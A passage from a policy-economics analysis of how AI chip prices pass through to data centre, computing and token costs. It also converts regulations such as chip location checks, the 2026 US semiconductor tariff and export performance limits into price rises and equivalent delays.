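Servers in turn account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The estimate is for a US site filled with Nvidia GB200 systems, which costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI converts the upfront cost into yearly payments, as the factor *a* does in the break-even rent. The total is then $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and capital costs make up about nine-tenths of it.

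Electricity is a small part of the total. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. The bill is therefore

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or about 7% of the yearly cost. Maintenance, staff, water and taxes make up most of the remaining running costs.

Other estimates give the hardware a similar share. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the typical construction cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware, including networks, and the other 32% to everything else. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a matching estimate from the brokerage Bernstein, that mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of the spending. The yearly shares also depend on how long servers last. If they lasted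 three years instead of the period Epoch AI normally assumes, the data centre in the first model would cost about $13 billion a year, and chips would make up a larger share of that cost.

If chips make up three-quarters of a server's cost and servers make up 60% of the data centre's cost, chips account for 45% of the cost of computing. This assumes that chips make up about the same share of the cost of a GB200 server as of an H100 server.

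### From the data centre to the AI company

Model developers also pay staff. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
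| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

If all the staff in the table and Anthropic's other costs are counted as research and training, computing makes up 59% of the cost of developing models at Anthropic, 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. With chips at 45% of computing costs, a 10% rise in chip prices would add about 2.6% to 3.4% to the cost of developing models. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because some employees sell or support products rather than develop models.

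Computing makes up most of the cost of serving customers. In 2025, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends directly on providing its product) went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. This figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

Spending has since shifted further from personnel towards computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on personnel (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). But these companies rent much of their computing, and the rent includes the owner's profit, so in a shortage chips can account for far less than 45% of what they pay.

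### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of producing tokens follows from the hourly cost of a chip and its throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

At 2 kilowatts per chip, a megawatt supports 500 chips, so Epoch AI's $8.5 million per megawatt comes to $17,000 per chip each year. An owner who sells 80% of the hours has to charge $2.43 an hour to cover this. This is more than the $2.08 calculated earlier for a B200 because it includes buildings, networks and staff.

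Temple 8 estimated 12,300 tokens per second for a B200 using 4-bit numbers, or about 44.3 million an hour. At $2.43 an hour, a million tokens cost 5.5 cents.

Suppose the chip becomes 10% more expensive. Chips account for $1.09 of the hourly cost, so the increase adds 11 cents and brings the total to $2.54. A million tokens then cost 5.7 cents, an increase of 4.5%.

Actual costs can be many times higher for a large model or for customers who want fast answers. The cost per token also depends on which tokens are counted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, for example, divides a server's throughput by its hourly rent and counts cached input, which takes little work to process, so the resulting cost per token is much lower than one for output alone. The percentage increase depends less on these choices. If throughput halves, a million tokens cost 11 cents instead of 5.5, but chips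 are still 45% of the cost and the increase is still 4.5%.

The general rule is

effective rise = cost share × price rise

When a product passes through several stages, the cost shares multiply. The table shows how a 10% rise in the price of a chip affects prices at each stage if each seller adds only its extra cost. The last row assumes a gross margin of 40%, the figure reported for Anthropic in 2025, which means the seller spends 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers.

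| Stage | Chips' share of the price | Effective rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100% | 10% |
| Server | 75% | 7.5% |
| Computing, or tokens at cost | 75% × 60% = 45% | 4.5% |
| Tokens sold at a 40% gross margin | 45% × 60% = 27% | 2.7% |

The same rule applies to the chip's components. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of AI chips' components, according to Epoch AI. If that share applies to a B200 that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000, the memory costs about $4,000, or 12% of the selling price. A 10% rise in memory prices would add a little over 1% to the price of the chip.

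The calculation assumes that buyers keep using the same mix of inputs. Over time they can adapt, for instance by keeping old chips in use longer, which makes the rise somewhat smaller.

### Why the list price may not move

The last row of the chain depends on what the seller does with its margin. Suppose it spends 5.5 cents to produce a million tokens and sells them for 9.1 cents. It could raise the price by 2.7% to just cover the extra cost, or by 4.5% to keep its margin at 40%. It could also leave the price alone and let its margin fall to about 37%.

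A developer with a wide margin has good reasons to keep its price unchanged. It sets prices based on what customers will pay and what rivals charge, usually in round numbers and when it launches a model. A 2.7% increase on a list price of $10 would be 27 cents. The developer can also pass the cost on less visibly, by making its next price cut smaller or later.

At September's rent of $6.75 an hour, a million tokens in the example cost 15 cents. The extra 11 cents an hour for the more expensive chip is only 1.6% of that rent. The rent might not rise even that much, because the chip shortage had already pushed it far above the owner's cost.

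Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show that higher computing costs reduced its profit, yet in September it cut the list price of its Opus models and the cached rate for Fable. Dina reports that its computing bill rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. About half of the bill was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable computing under its long contracts. The bill also includes training, so some of the increase may come from extra research rather than more expensive chip-hours.

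A company with wide margins on each token may still be unable to absorb much extra cost, because those margins also have to pay for research. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter, despite revenue of $17 billion.

### Why better algorithms don't make the chip cost smaller

Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task to a third within a year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. A task that cost $3.00 then costs $1.00. If a rule has made computing 4.5% more expensive, the task costs about $1.05 instead. Customers still pay far less than they did a year earlier, but they pay 4.5% more than they would without the rule, because the algorithms would have improved just as much without it.

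The rule's extra cost per task falls from 13.5 cents to 4.5 cents. But if people use the savings to run three times as many tasks, they need as much computing as before and pay the same total for the rule.

Better algorithms would reduce the cost of the rule only if the rule led developers to find savings they would otherwise have missed. This could happen. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing may push AI companies to work harder on serving models efficiently, and higher chip prices would give them the same incentive. The additional savings would be hard to measure because algorithms are improving so quickly anyway.

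## Estimating what a regulation adds to the price

Few regulations specify the percentage they add to the price of computing. A government may set up a programme with a fixed budget, require an extra part in every chip, charge a tariff, limit what a chip can do, or make buyers wait for a licence. Each of these needs its own method of conversion into a percentage price increase, which can then be compared with the fall in computing prices.

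The table gives an example of each conversion, assuming that buyers pay the whole cost. In the examples, the chip sells for $35,000 and performance per dollar grows by 40% a year. The yearly spending of $196 billion is the 2025 total of Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Rule | Rise in the price of computing | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed programme cost | Yearly cost ÷ yearly spending on chips | $15 million ÷ $196 billion | 0.008% |
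| Cost per chip | Added cost ÷ price of the chip | $320 ÷ $35,000 | 0.9% |
| Delay in delivery | *e*<sup>*g* × years of delay</sup> − 1 | Three months | 8.8% |
| Percentage levy | Rate × share of purchases it covers | 25% × 80% | 20% |
| Cap on performance | Normal performance per dollar ÷ capped performance per dollar − 1 | 1 ÷ 0.33 − 1 | 200% |

### Checking where chips are

Smugglers have moved export-controlled AI chips to China through shell companies in other countries. A location check would make this harder. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

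The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers such checks feasible in software alone. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Another IAPS estimate, which appears in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher. It assumes 100 to 500 new servers near the world's big data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The first estimate may cover little more than the software. The servers could also cost less, because a demonstration on H100s relied on servers that Google already rents out.

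The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some mechanism for detecting diversion. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that the government would need ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million over 2026–2031. For companies, CBO says only that one duty, giving the government information on request, would cost less than $214 million a year, which is a legal threshold and not a forecast. CBO leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms because exporters of these chips already need a licence and the law doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates.

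The most expensive server network and the government's $2.4 million a year would together cost about $15 million a year, or $2.70 per $35,000 chip. The bill covers only exports, so foreign buyers might bear the whole amount. If they made a quarter of all purchases, they would pay about $11 per chip, or 0.03% of the price. Even a cost of $214 million a year, spread over all chips, would add only 0.11% to the price.

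Inspections could cost more. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which includes periodic on-site audits among the mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose. If an audit cost $20,000, it would add $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $2,000 per chip, or nearly 6% of the purchase price, at a site with ten. Exempting small sites would avoid the high cost per chip, but it could miss smuggled chips, because smugglers also deal in small batches.

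The industry's objections are mostly about feasibility and trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, Congress was considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation.

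### Security hardware inside the chip

Some proposals go further and would put security circuits in the chip itself, for instance to detect tampering or to disable the chip if it lacks a valid licence. There seems to be no public estimate of how much this would add to the price of an AI chip, so we can only estimate how large the cost would have to be to matter.

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If security circuits made manufacturing 5% more expensive, they would add $320 per chip, or 0.9% of a $35,000 price. Design work is a fixed cost, so the same requirement could be trivial for Nvidia but serious for a start-up. A $100 million redesign adds $25 per chip for a company that sells four million chips, as Nvidia did with the H100's generation, but $1,000 per chip for one that sells 100,000.

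The circuits could also slow the chip down. A chip that loses 2% of its speed does 2% less work for the same money, so each operation costs 1 ÷ 0.98 = 1.0204 times as much, or 2.04% more. On a $35,000 chip, that is equivalent to a price rise of about $710, more than twice the manufacturing cost in the example, so an estimate that covers only parts and design could leave out the largest cost.

### Making buyers wait

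A buyer who agrees to pay $35,000 for a chip and gets it three months late has overpaid, because by then the same computing would normally cost less. If the computing a dollar buys grows 40% a year, the price falls in three months to $35,000 ÷ 1.088, or about $32,200. The delay is equivalent to a price rise of 8.8%. If the buyer paid in advance, three months' interest at 7% a year adds another 1.7%.

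This method fails when prices aren't falling, as with rents in the 2026 shortage. Another method is to count the income the chip would have earned during the delay. A B200 with its share of the server costs $54,000. If its owner sells 80% of the hours, a three-month delay loses 1,752 hours of rent. At the break-even rent of $2.08 an hour, the owner loses about $3,300 after saving on electricity, or 6% of the purchase price. At September's rent of $6.75, the loss is about $11,500, or 21%. These figures assume that the chip goes out of service on the same date however late it arrives. If it stays in service three months longer instead, the loss is smaller.

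When a rule is cheap to comply with, delay could easily be its largest cost. The original Chip Security Act gave companies 180 days to comply, and the committee's version gives up to a year. Transformer reports that some critics consider 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while IAPS thinks the location checks could be ready in as little as six months. If exports had to stop for six months while manufacturers prepared, foreign buyers would face the equivalent of an 18% price rise, on top of the few dollars per chip that the checks themselves would cost.

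### The US semiconductor tariff

On 15 January 2026 the United States began charging a 25% duty on certain AI chips and products that contain them. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The duty applies only to chips in two narrow bands, according to the proclamation's text in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The last column lists the chips named in Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026).

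| Total Processing Performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but the duty does not apply to it because its memory is slower. The duty also does not apply to the B200, because its memory is faster than the upper limit of both bands.

The narrow scope makes sense if the main target is chips on their way to China. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the tariff fits an earlier decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and that the administration described the target as chips that importers later export. Importers can often reclaim duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds, so the full 25% applies to an H200 that passes through the United States on its way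 to China.

Seven exemptions apply to chips that stay in the country, covering data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The data-centre exemption applies to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Smaller facilities must qualify under another exemption. In practice the duty has barely affected AI companies. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid no meaningful duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

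The exemption may not last. The proclamation announced a possible second phase with broader tariffs on chips and products containing them, and it required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips. The government had not published that report by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). In early September the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration was working on a "targeted" chip tariff that companies producing in the United States would not have to pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). In late October the exemption was still under review.

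The US is preparing a separate set of tariffs. On 25 November the USTR (2026), the office that runs US trade policy, found that 14 economies' policies on excess manufacturing capacity burden American commerce. The draft rates run from 15% for Taiwan, Japan and several others to 35% for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The draft for Taiwan exempts servers, processing units and chips, but it covers power supplies, batteries and fans that arrive separately, unless they are for civil aircraft (羅, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, 2026). The USTR had not yet issued a finding on Mexico, the other large supplier of servers. None of these tariffs is in effect, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027.

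### What removing the exemption would cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (October 2026) calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centres and would put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk over 2027–2031, or $180 billion a year.

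The percentage is a product of three numbers, which CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), the original version from June, explains:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

Computing equipment makes up 78% of spending on data centres, the United States imports 80% of that equipment, and the tariff is 25%. CCIA also assumes that importers pass on close to 100% of the duty. The table shows the effect of changing one of these four assumptions.

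| Assumption changed | Tax on construction |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Imports are 95% of equipment instead of 80% | 18.5% |
| Equipment is 68% of spending instead of 78% | 13.6% |
| Builders bear half of the duty | 7.8% |
| The rate is 10% | 6.2% |
| Servers are exempt, other equipment is not | 4.7% |

The first two changes have support. CCIA itself cites census figures showing that more than 95% of servers are imported, and the 68% share comes from Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs. One change raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so 15.6% is a reasonable figure for the tariff that CCIA describes.

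The government might not impose that tariff. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief by a Washington think tank, concludes that a tariff with an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would probably add little cost, because Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC and the largest cloud companies have made such commitments. Lutnick's remarks in September suggested a similar exemption, but for companies that produce in the country, which is a stricter test than committing to do so. CCIA paid for the CSIS brief, but this finding didn't suit its interests.

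CSIS's cost estimate should be used with care because it applies the tariff to practically every chip, while the brief also states that the United States imports only 60% of the chips it uses. CSIS finds that chips account for 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres, and that a 100% tariff on chips and everything containing them would add $1.44 trillion, or 53%, to a $2.7 trillion building programme. On that basis, a 25% tariff would add about 13%, but if it fell only on the imported 60%, it would add 8%. CSIS is more convincing on which goods the tariff has to cover. About 80% of imported chips arrive inside other products, so a tariff that exempted bare chips but not servers would add only about a fifth less to costs.

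CCIA's $180 billion a year is much less certain than its 15.6%. In June the figure was $90 billion. The tax rate has not changed since then, and the increase comes mainly from a larger forecast of how much companies will build. To get from the tax to the lost investment, CCIA divides builders into three groups and assigns each a share of spending that they would cancel, postpone beyond the period or move abroad:

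60% × 10% + 30% × 40% + 10% × 20% = 20%

The three groups are, in order, big technology companies that pay from their own cash, developers that rely on borrowed money, and everyone else. CCIA gives reasons for these shares but doesn't derive them from data. The 40% for indebted developers contributes more than half of the total.

CCIA assumes that chip sellers pass the whole tariff on to those developers, and that the developers pass on little or nothing to their customers. Under these assumptions, it has reason to worry about them. Suppose a developer borrows 70% of a project's cost at 7% and expects to earn 15% a year on the rest over five years. If the project costs 15.6% more and the rent stays the same, the developer doesn't get its own money back. But the rent would probably rise, because a tariff raises costs for everyone who builds in the United States, and if some developers cancel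 projects, the others can charge more.

CCIA then counts each dollar of lost construction as a dollar of lost US output, although by its own figures 62% of that dollar is spent on imported equipment. It makes up the difference by adding the profits that American chip designers earn on chips made abroad, and by assuming that construction stimulates other business. Both steps are doubtful in a shortage, and CCIA's October update describes the inputs for data centres as scarce. Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else and keep the profit, and other sites would soon take on the electricians and turbines from a cancelled one.

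Finally, much of the cost is a transfer from companies to the Treasury. In the June version, companies would pay about $70 billion a year in duty before any cancellations.

The figure to compare with falling prices is how much the regulation raises the price of computing. If servers account for 60% of a data centre's yearly cost and 80% of them are imported, a 25% duty on the imported servers raises that cost by 12%. This is far more than any plausible location check would add.

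### Limits on performance

An export limit can cost buyers more than any of these rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US limits on chips for China, and its TPP is about 15% of the H100's. Nvidia charged less for the H20, but cut the price by less than the performance. In Epoch AI's data, the H20 provides 0.31 to 0.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. On the same scale, the H100 was at 0.89 in early 2024, before its price fell. An operation on an H20 therefore cost 2.8 to 3.1 times as much as on the hardware other buyers could get in the same quarter, a price rise of roughly 180% to 210%.

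Buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The same peak computing power would have cost about $6 billion at the H100's performance per dollar. The $12 billion difference is a rough measure of what the limit cost buyers, and none of it went to the US government.

These figures count only arithmetic. The limits that shaped the H20 restricted processing performance but not memory, so Nvidia gave the chip 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100 has. During inference, arithmetic is the bottleneck while a model processes the prompt, because it can handle many tokens at once. Bandwidth matters more while the model generates its answer, so an H20 can match or even beat an H100 at that stage.

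Epoch AI's ratio implies a price of about $12,000 for an H20. The comparison then looks very different depending on the work.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 compared with H100, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $26,000 | About $12,000 | – |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,400 | About one-third |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | About 2.5 times |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | About 2.5 times |

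The threefold price is a fair estimate for training, and perhaps too low. Training needs a lot of arithmetic, and it takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. Each H20 also needs a place in a server and a network connection. For writing long answers, the H20 may have been the better buy. The cost for a service that does both is somewhere in between, so no single percentage describes the cost of this limit.

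The percentage also depends on the date. By the third quarter of 2025, the limit had not changed, but buyers outside China had switched to better chips. The best-selling chip outside China was Nvidia's GB300, which offered about seven times the H20's performance per dollar.

### Who pays in a competitive market

All these conversions assume that the buyer bears the full cost. How much of that cost a seller can pass on depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to the price. Economists measure these reactions with elasticities, which give the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.

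Suppose a levy of *t* dollars per chip separates the price *p* that buyers pay from the amount *p* − *t* that sellers keep. The market is in balance when buyers want as many chips as sellers supply:

*D*(*p*) = *S*(*p* − *t*)

If the levy rises slightly, *p* has to change until the two sides match again. For a small levy, that gives

pass-through = ε<sub>S</sub> ÷ (ε<sub>S</sub> + ε<sub>D</sub>)

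where ε<sub>S</sub> is the elasticity of supply and ε<sub>D</sub> the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. The side that reacts less to the price bears more of the levy.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses a demand elasticity of 1.3 for computers, phones and similar goods. AI companies racing each other may respond less to price, so the table also shows the result for an elasticity of 0.5.

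| Elasticity of supply | Pass-through if demand elasticity is 1.3 | Pass-through if demand elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 43% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 89% |
| Very large | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Sellers bear most of a levy in its first few months, because manufacturers can hardly produce more chips that quickly at any price. If the levy lasts several years, manufacturers can build factories, which makes supply elastic, and buyers pay most of it.

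When supply is fixed, a levy changes neither the number of chips nor what buyers will pay for them. If a chip sells for $35,000 and the government adds a 25% charge to the seller's price, the seller has to lower its price to $28,000 to keep the total at $35,000. The seller will still accept $28,000 because it is more than four times what the chip costs to make, so the levy comes out of the profit that scarcity had created. Some of that profit may belong to the cloud companies that own the chips, in which case the levy reduces their earnings and leaves the rent their customers pay unchanged.

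A tariff in one country is different because the seller can sell its chips elsewhere. Suppose the worldwide supply is fixed, the United States buys three-quarters of it, and buyers everywhere react equally to price. For a small tariff, the seller's price falls by three-quarters of the duty, and American buyers pay the other quarter. With a 25% tariff, they pay roughly 6% more, while buyers in other countries pay less.

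### Who pays when the seller has market power

Nvidia has enough market power to set its price well above cost, so it balances a higher profit per chip against lost sales. How much a regulation raises that price depends on how demand changes as the price rises, and two textbook cases give very different answers. The example used here is a 25% tariff on the selling price of a chip that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000.

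In the first case, demand is a straight line, so buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises. The seller profits most by cutting its price to $28,640. With the duty, the buyer pays $35,800, only 2.3% more than before the duty.

In the second case, the elasticity of demand is the same at every price. The seller then does best by charging a fixed multiple of its cost, so it leaves its price at $35,000. The buyer pays the full 25% on top of that, for a total of $43,750.

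The price increase from the $320 of security hardware depends just as much on the shape of demand. With straight-line demand, the price rises by half the added cost, $160, or 0.5%. With constant elasticity, the seller marks up the added cost by the same factor as its other costs, so the price rises by $1,750, or 5%, which is more than five times what the rule costs the manufacturer. Nobody has measured the demand for AI chips well enough to choose between these cases.

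CCIA argues that pass-through will be close to 100% because few companies supply the chips and there are no domestic alternatives. The lack of alternatives makes buyers less sensitive to price. But concentration can also reduce pass-through, since a seller with Nvidia's 75% gross margin has room to absorb some of the added cost and a competitive seller doesn't.

### Evidence from other tariffs

Evidence from past US tariffs supports CCIA's assumption more than the theory does. The economists Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found that foreign sellers hardly lowered their prices in response to the 2018 tariffs, so US importers bore almost the whole cost. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American companies and consumers bore close to 90% of the cost of the much broader 2025 tariffs.

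Importers don't always pass on the cost of a tariff. Cavallo and colleagues found that the 2018 tariffs raised prices at the border far more than prices in shops, because retailers accepted lower margins. Similarly, a tariff could raise the price of a server by its full amount and still have little effect on the price of a token.

Steel was an exception at the border too. About a year after the 2018 tariff, foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to bear about half of it. AI chips could be another exception, since few imports carry such high margins or have been so scarce. The January 2026 tariff can't show whether they are, because it applied to so few of the chips that AI companies bought.

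## Turning a price rise into lost time

The delay is the price rise a buyer faces, after accounting for cost shares and pass-through, divided by the rate at which AI computing prices fall. Choosing that rate is difficult, since a 10% rise amounts to a delay of two weeks under one published trend and twenty months under another.

### The delay equivalent

Suppose a unit of computing costs *P*<sub>0</sub> today and its price falls at a steady log rate *g*. After *t* years, the price is

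*P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>−*gt*</sup>

Now a rule raises the price by a fraction *r*, so that at every date buyers pay 1 + *r* times what they otherwise would. The delay equivalent *T* is the time until the higher price has fallen back to *P*<sub>0</sub>:

(1 + *r*) × *P*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup> = *P*<sub>0</sub>

Dividing both sides by *P*<sub>0</sub> and taking logarithms gives ln(1 + *r*) − *gT* = 0, and therefore

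*T* = ln(1 + *r*) ÷ *g*

For a 10% rise and a gain of 49% a year, *T* is 2.9 months.

*T* is also how far the rule keeps buyers behind at every later date. The price of computing would halve in 20.9 months without the rule, but buyers wait 23.8 months for that same price under it. The lag stays at 2.9 months for as long as the rule and the trend last. So "falling prices will cancel the cost in three months" and "the rule puts buyers three months behind for good" describe the same situation.

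For small rises, ln(1 + *r*) is close to *r*, so dividing the percentage by *g* is accurate enough. For large rises, this shortcut overstates the delay. If the price triples (*r* = 2), the shortcut gives five years and the formula gives 2.8. If several rules each raise the price by a percentage, their delays add up.

The formula works only if the rise stays the same in percentage terms, which a charge fixed in dollars does not. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens, discusses a tax on FLOP as a serious alternative. Suppose a government charged a fixed amount per operation, equal to 10% of today's price. After two years at the 49% trend, the charge would be 22% of the price before tax. Buyers would get back to today's price after 3.2 months, but they would reach half of today's price 6.7 months late, and the price including the charge could never fall below a tenth of today's.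 A fixed charge per chip has the opposite effect, because each new generation of chips spreads the charge over more operations.

### Delays for different rises and trends

The table applies the formula to six price rises. The 15.6% is the industry estimate of how much a 25% tariff would add to the cost of building data centres, and the threefold price is roughly the effect of the H20's limits on training. The chip trends are the slow period from 2023 to mid-2024, the long-run rate of about 40% a year, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–2025 with its 90% interval. The token trend is Gundlach and colleagues' range for the price at fixed performance.

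| Rise the buyer faces | Chips, 6% a year | Chips, 40% a year | Chips, 49% a year (36–66%) | Tokens, 5 to 10 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 months | 11 days | 9 days (7–12) | 2 days |
| 5% | 10 months | 1.7 months | 1.5 months (1.2–1.9) | 8–11 days |
| 10% | 20 months | 3.4 months | 2.9 months (2.3–3.7) | 15–22 days |
| 15.6% | 2.5 years | 5.2 months | 4.4 months (3.4–5.7) | 23–33 days |
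| 25% | 3.8 years | 8.0 months | 6.7 months (5.3–8.7) | 35–51 days |
| 200% (threefold price) | 19 years | 3.3 years | 2.8 years (2.2–3.6) | 6–8 months |

The statistical uncertainty in the 49% matters much less than the choice of column.

### Matching the trend to the price

For a company that buys chips, a 10% price rise undoes about three months of decline in the purchase price of computing. A customer who buys tokens faces a smaller rise, and token prices fall much faster. When chips become 10% more expensive, tokens sold at a 40% gross margin cost 2.7% more, and falling token prices offset that increase in four to six days.

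Using the token price trend for a chip buyer would make the delay four to six times too short, because most of the fall in token prices comes from better algorithms, which don't reduce what a company pays for a chip. Better algorithms do make each chip more useful, by a factor of about three a year, and this matters to a developer that runs its own models and wants to know when a given task will cost what it used to. But a cloud company sells chip-hours, so the gain from better algorithms goes mainly to its customers.

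The trend in token prices is the right one to use for a tax on tokens. If sellers passed a 10% sales tax on to customers in full, customers would lose the 15 to 22 days shown in the table. A customer who can't switch models would lose far more time, because the price of an existing model has fallen by only about 10% a year. That customer would lose about three months even from the 2.7% rise.

Buyers under an export limit may get no benefit from the hardware trend. Scharre (2024), of the think tank CNAS, made an early conversion of this kind in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which projected that by 2027, developers restricted to older chips would pay about ten times as much for training and be two to three years behind the frontier. The formula gives a similar delay if *g* is the rate of progress in algorithms alone. Scharre assumed that the computing needed for a given result halves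 every eight to nine months, so a tenfold cost increase would take 2.2 to 2.5 years to cancel. At the 49% hardware trend it would take 5.8 years, but these developers don't have access to the chips behind that trend.

The bottom row of the table therefore doesn't apply to Chinese buyers of the H20, at least in its chip columns. If algorithms reduce the cost of a task threefold a year, a threefold penalty puts these buyers about a year behind. They fall further behind as long as the limit stays the same, because chips elsewhere keep improving. If those chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms keep reducing costs threefold, the gap grows by more than four months every year. Scharre's estimate also depends on restricted developers learning about new algorithms, and he noted that some leading laboratories had begun to keep theirs secret.

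### Why the starting date matters

Chips don't improve at a steady rate, so the actual delay depends on when a rule begins. To make up for a 10% price rise, average performance per dollar has to rise 10% above its level in the quarter when the rule began. The table shows how long that would have taken, based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Quarter in which a 10% rise begins | Quarter in which buyers have recovered | Wait |
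|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | Q3 2024 | 18 months |
| Q2 2023 | Q2 2024 | 12 months |
| Q4 2023 | Q3 2024 | 9 months |
| Q2 2024 | Q4 2024 | 6 months |
| Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | 3 months |
| Q3 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 | More than 3 months |

The 49% trend gives 2.9 months in every row. That would have been about right for a rule that began while buyers were moving to Blackwell chips, but far too short for one that began in 2023. Average performance per dollar fell for a while in early 2023 because a growing share of spending went to the H100, which offered less of it than some other chips on sale.

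A rule that takes effect just before a new generation ships in volume therefore delays buyers much less than one that takes effect just after they have switched to it. When a rule's starting date is known, the expected timing and price of the next generation give a better estimate of the delay than the average trend does.

### The effect on training

If computing gets 10% more expensive, a developer with a fixed budget can buy 1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.909 times as much, or 9.1% less. On a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the loss is about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

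In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 9.1% loss of computing equals ln(1.10) ÷ ln(5) = 0.059 years of growth, or 22 days. Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year gives 19 to 25 days.

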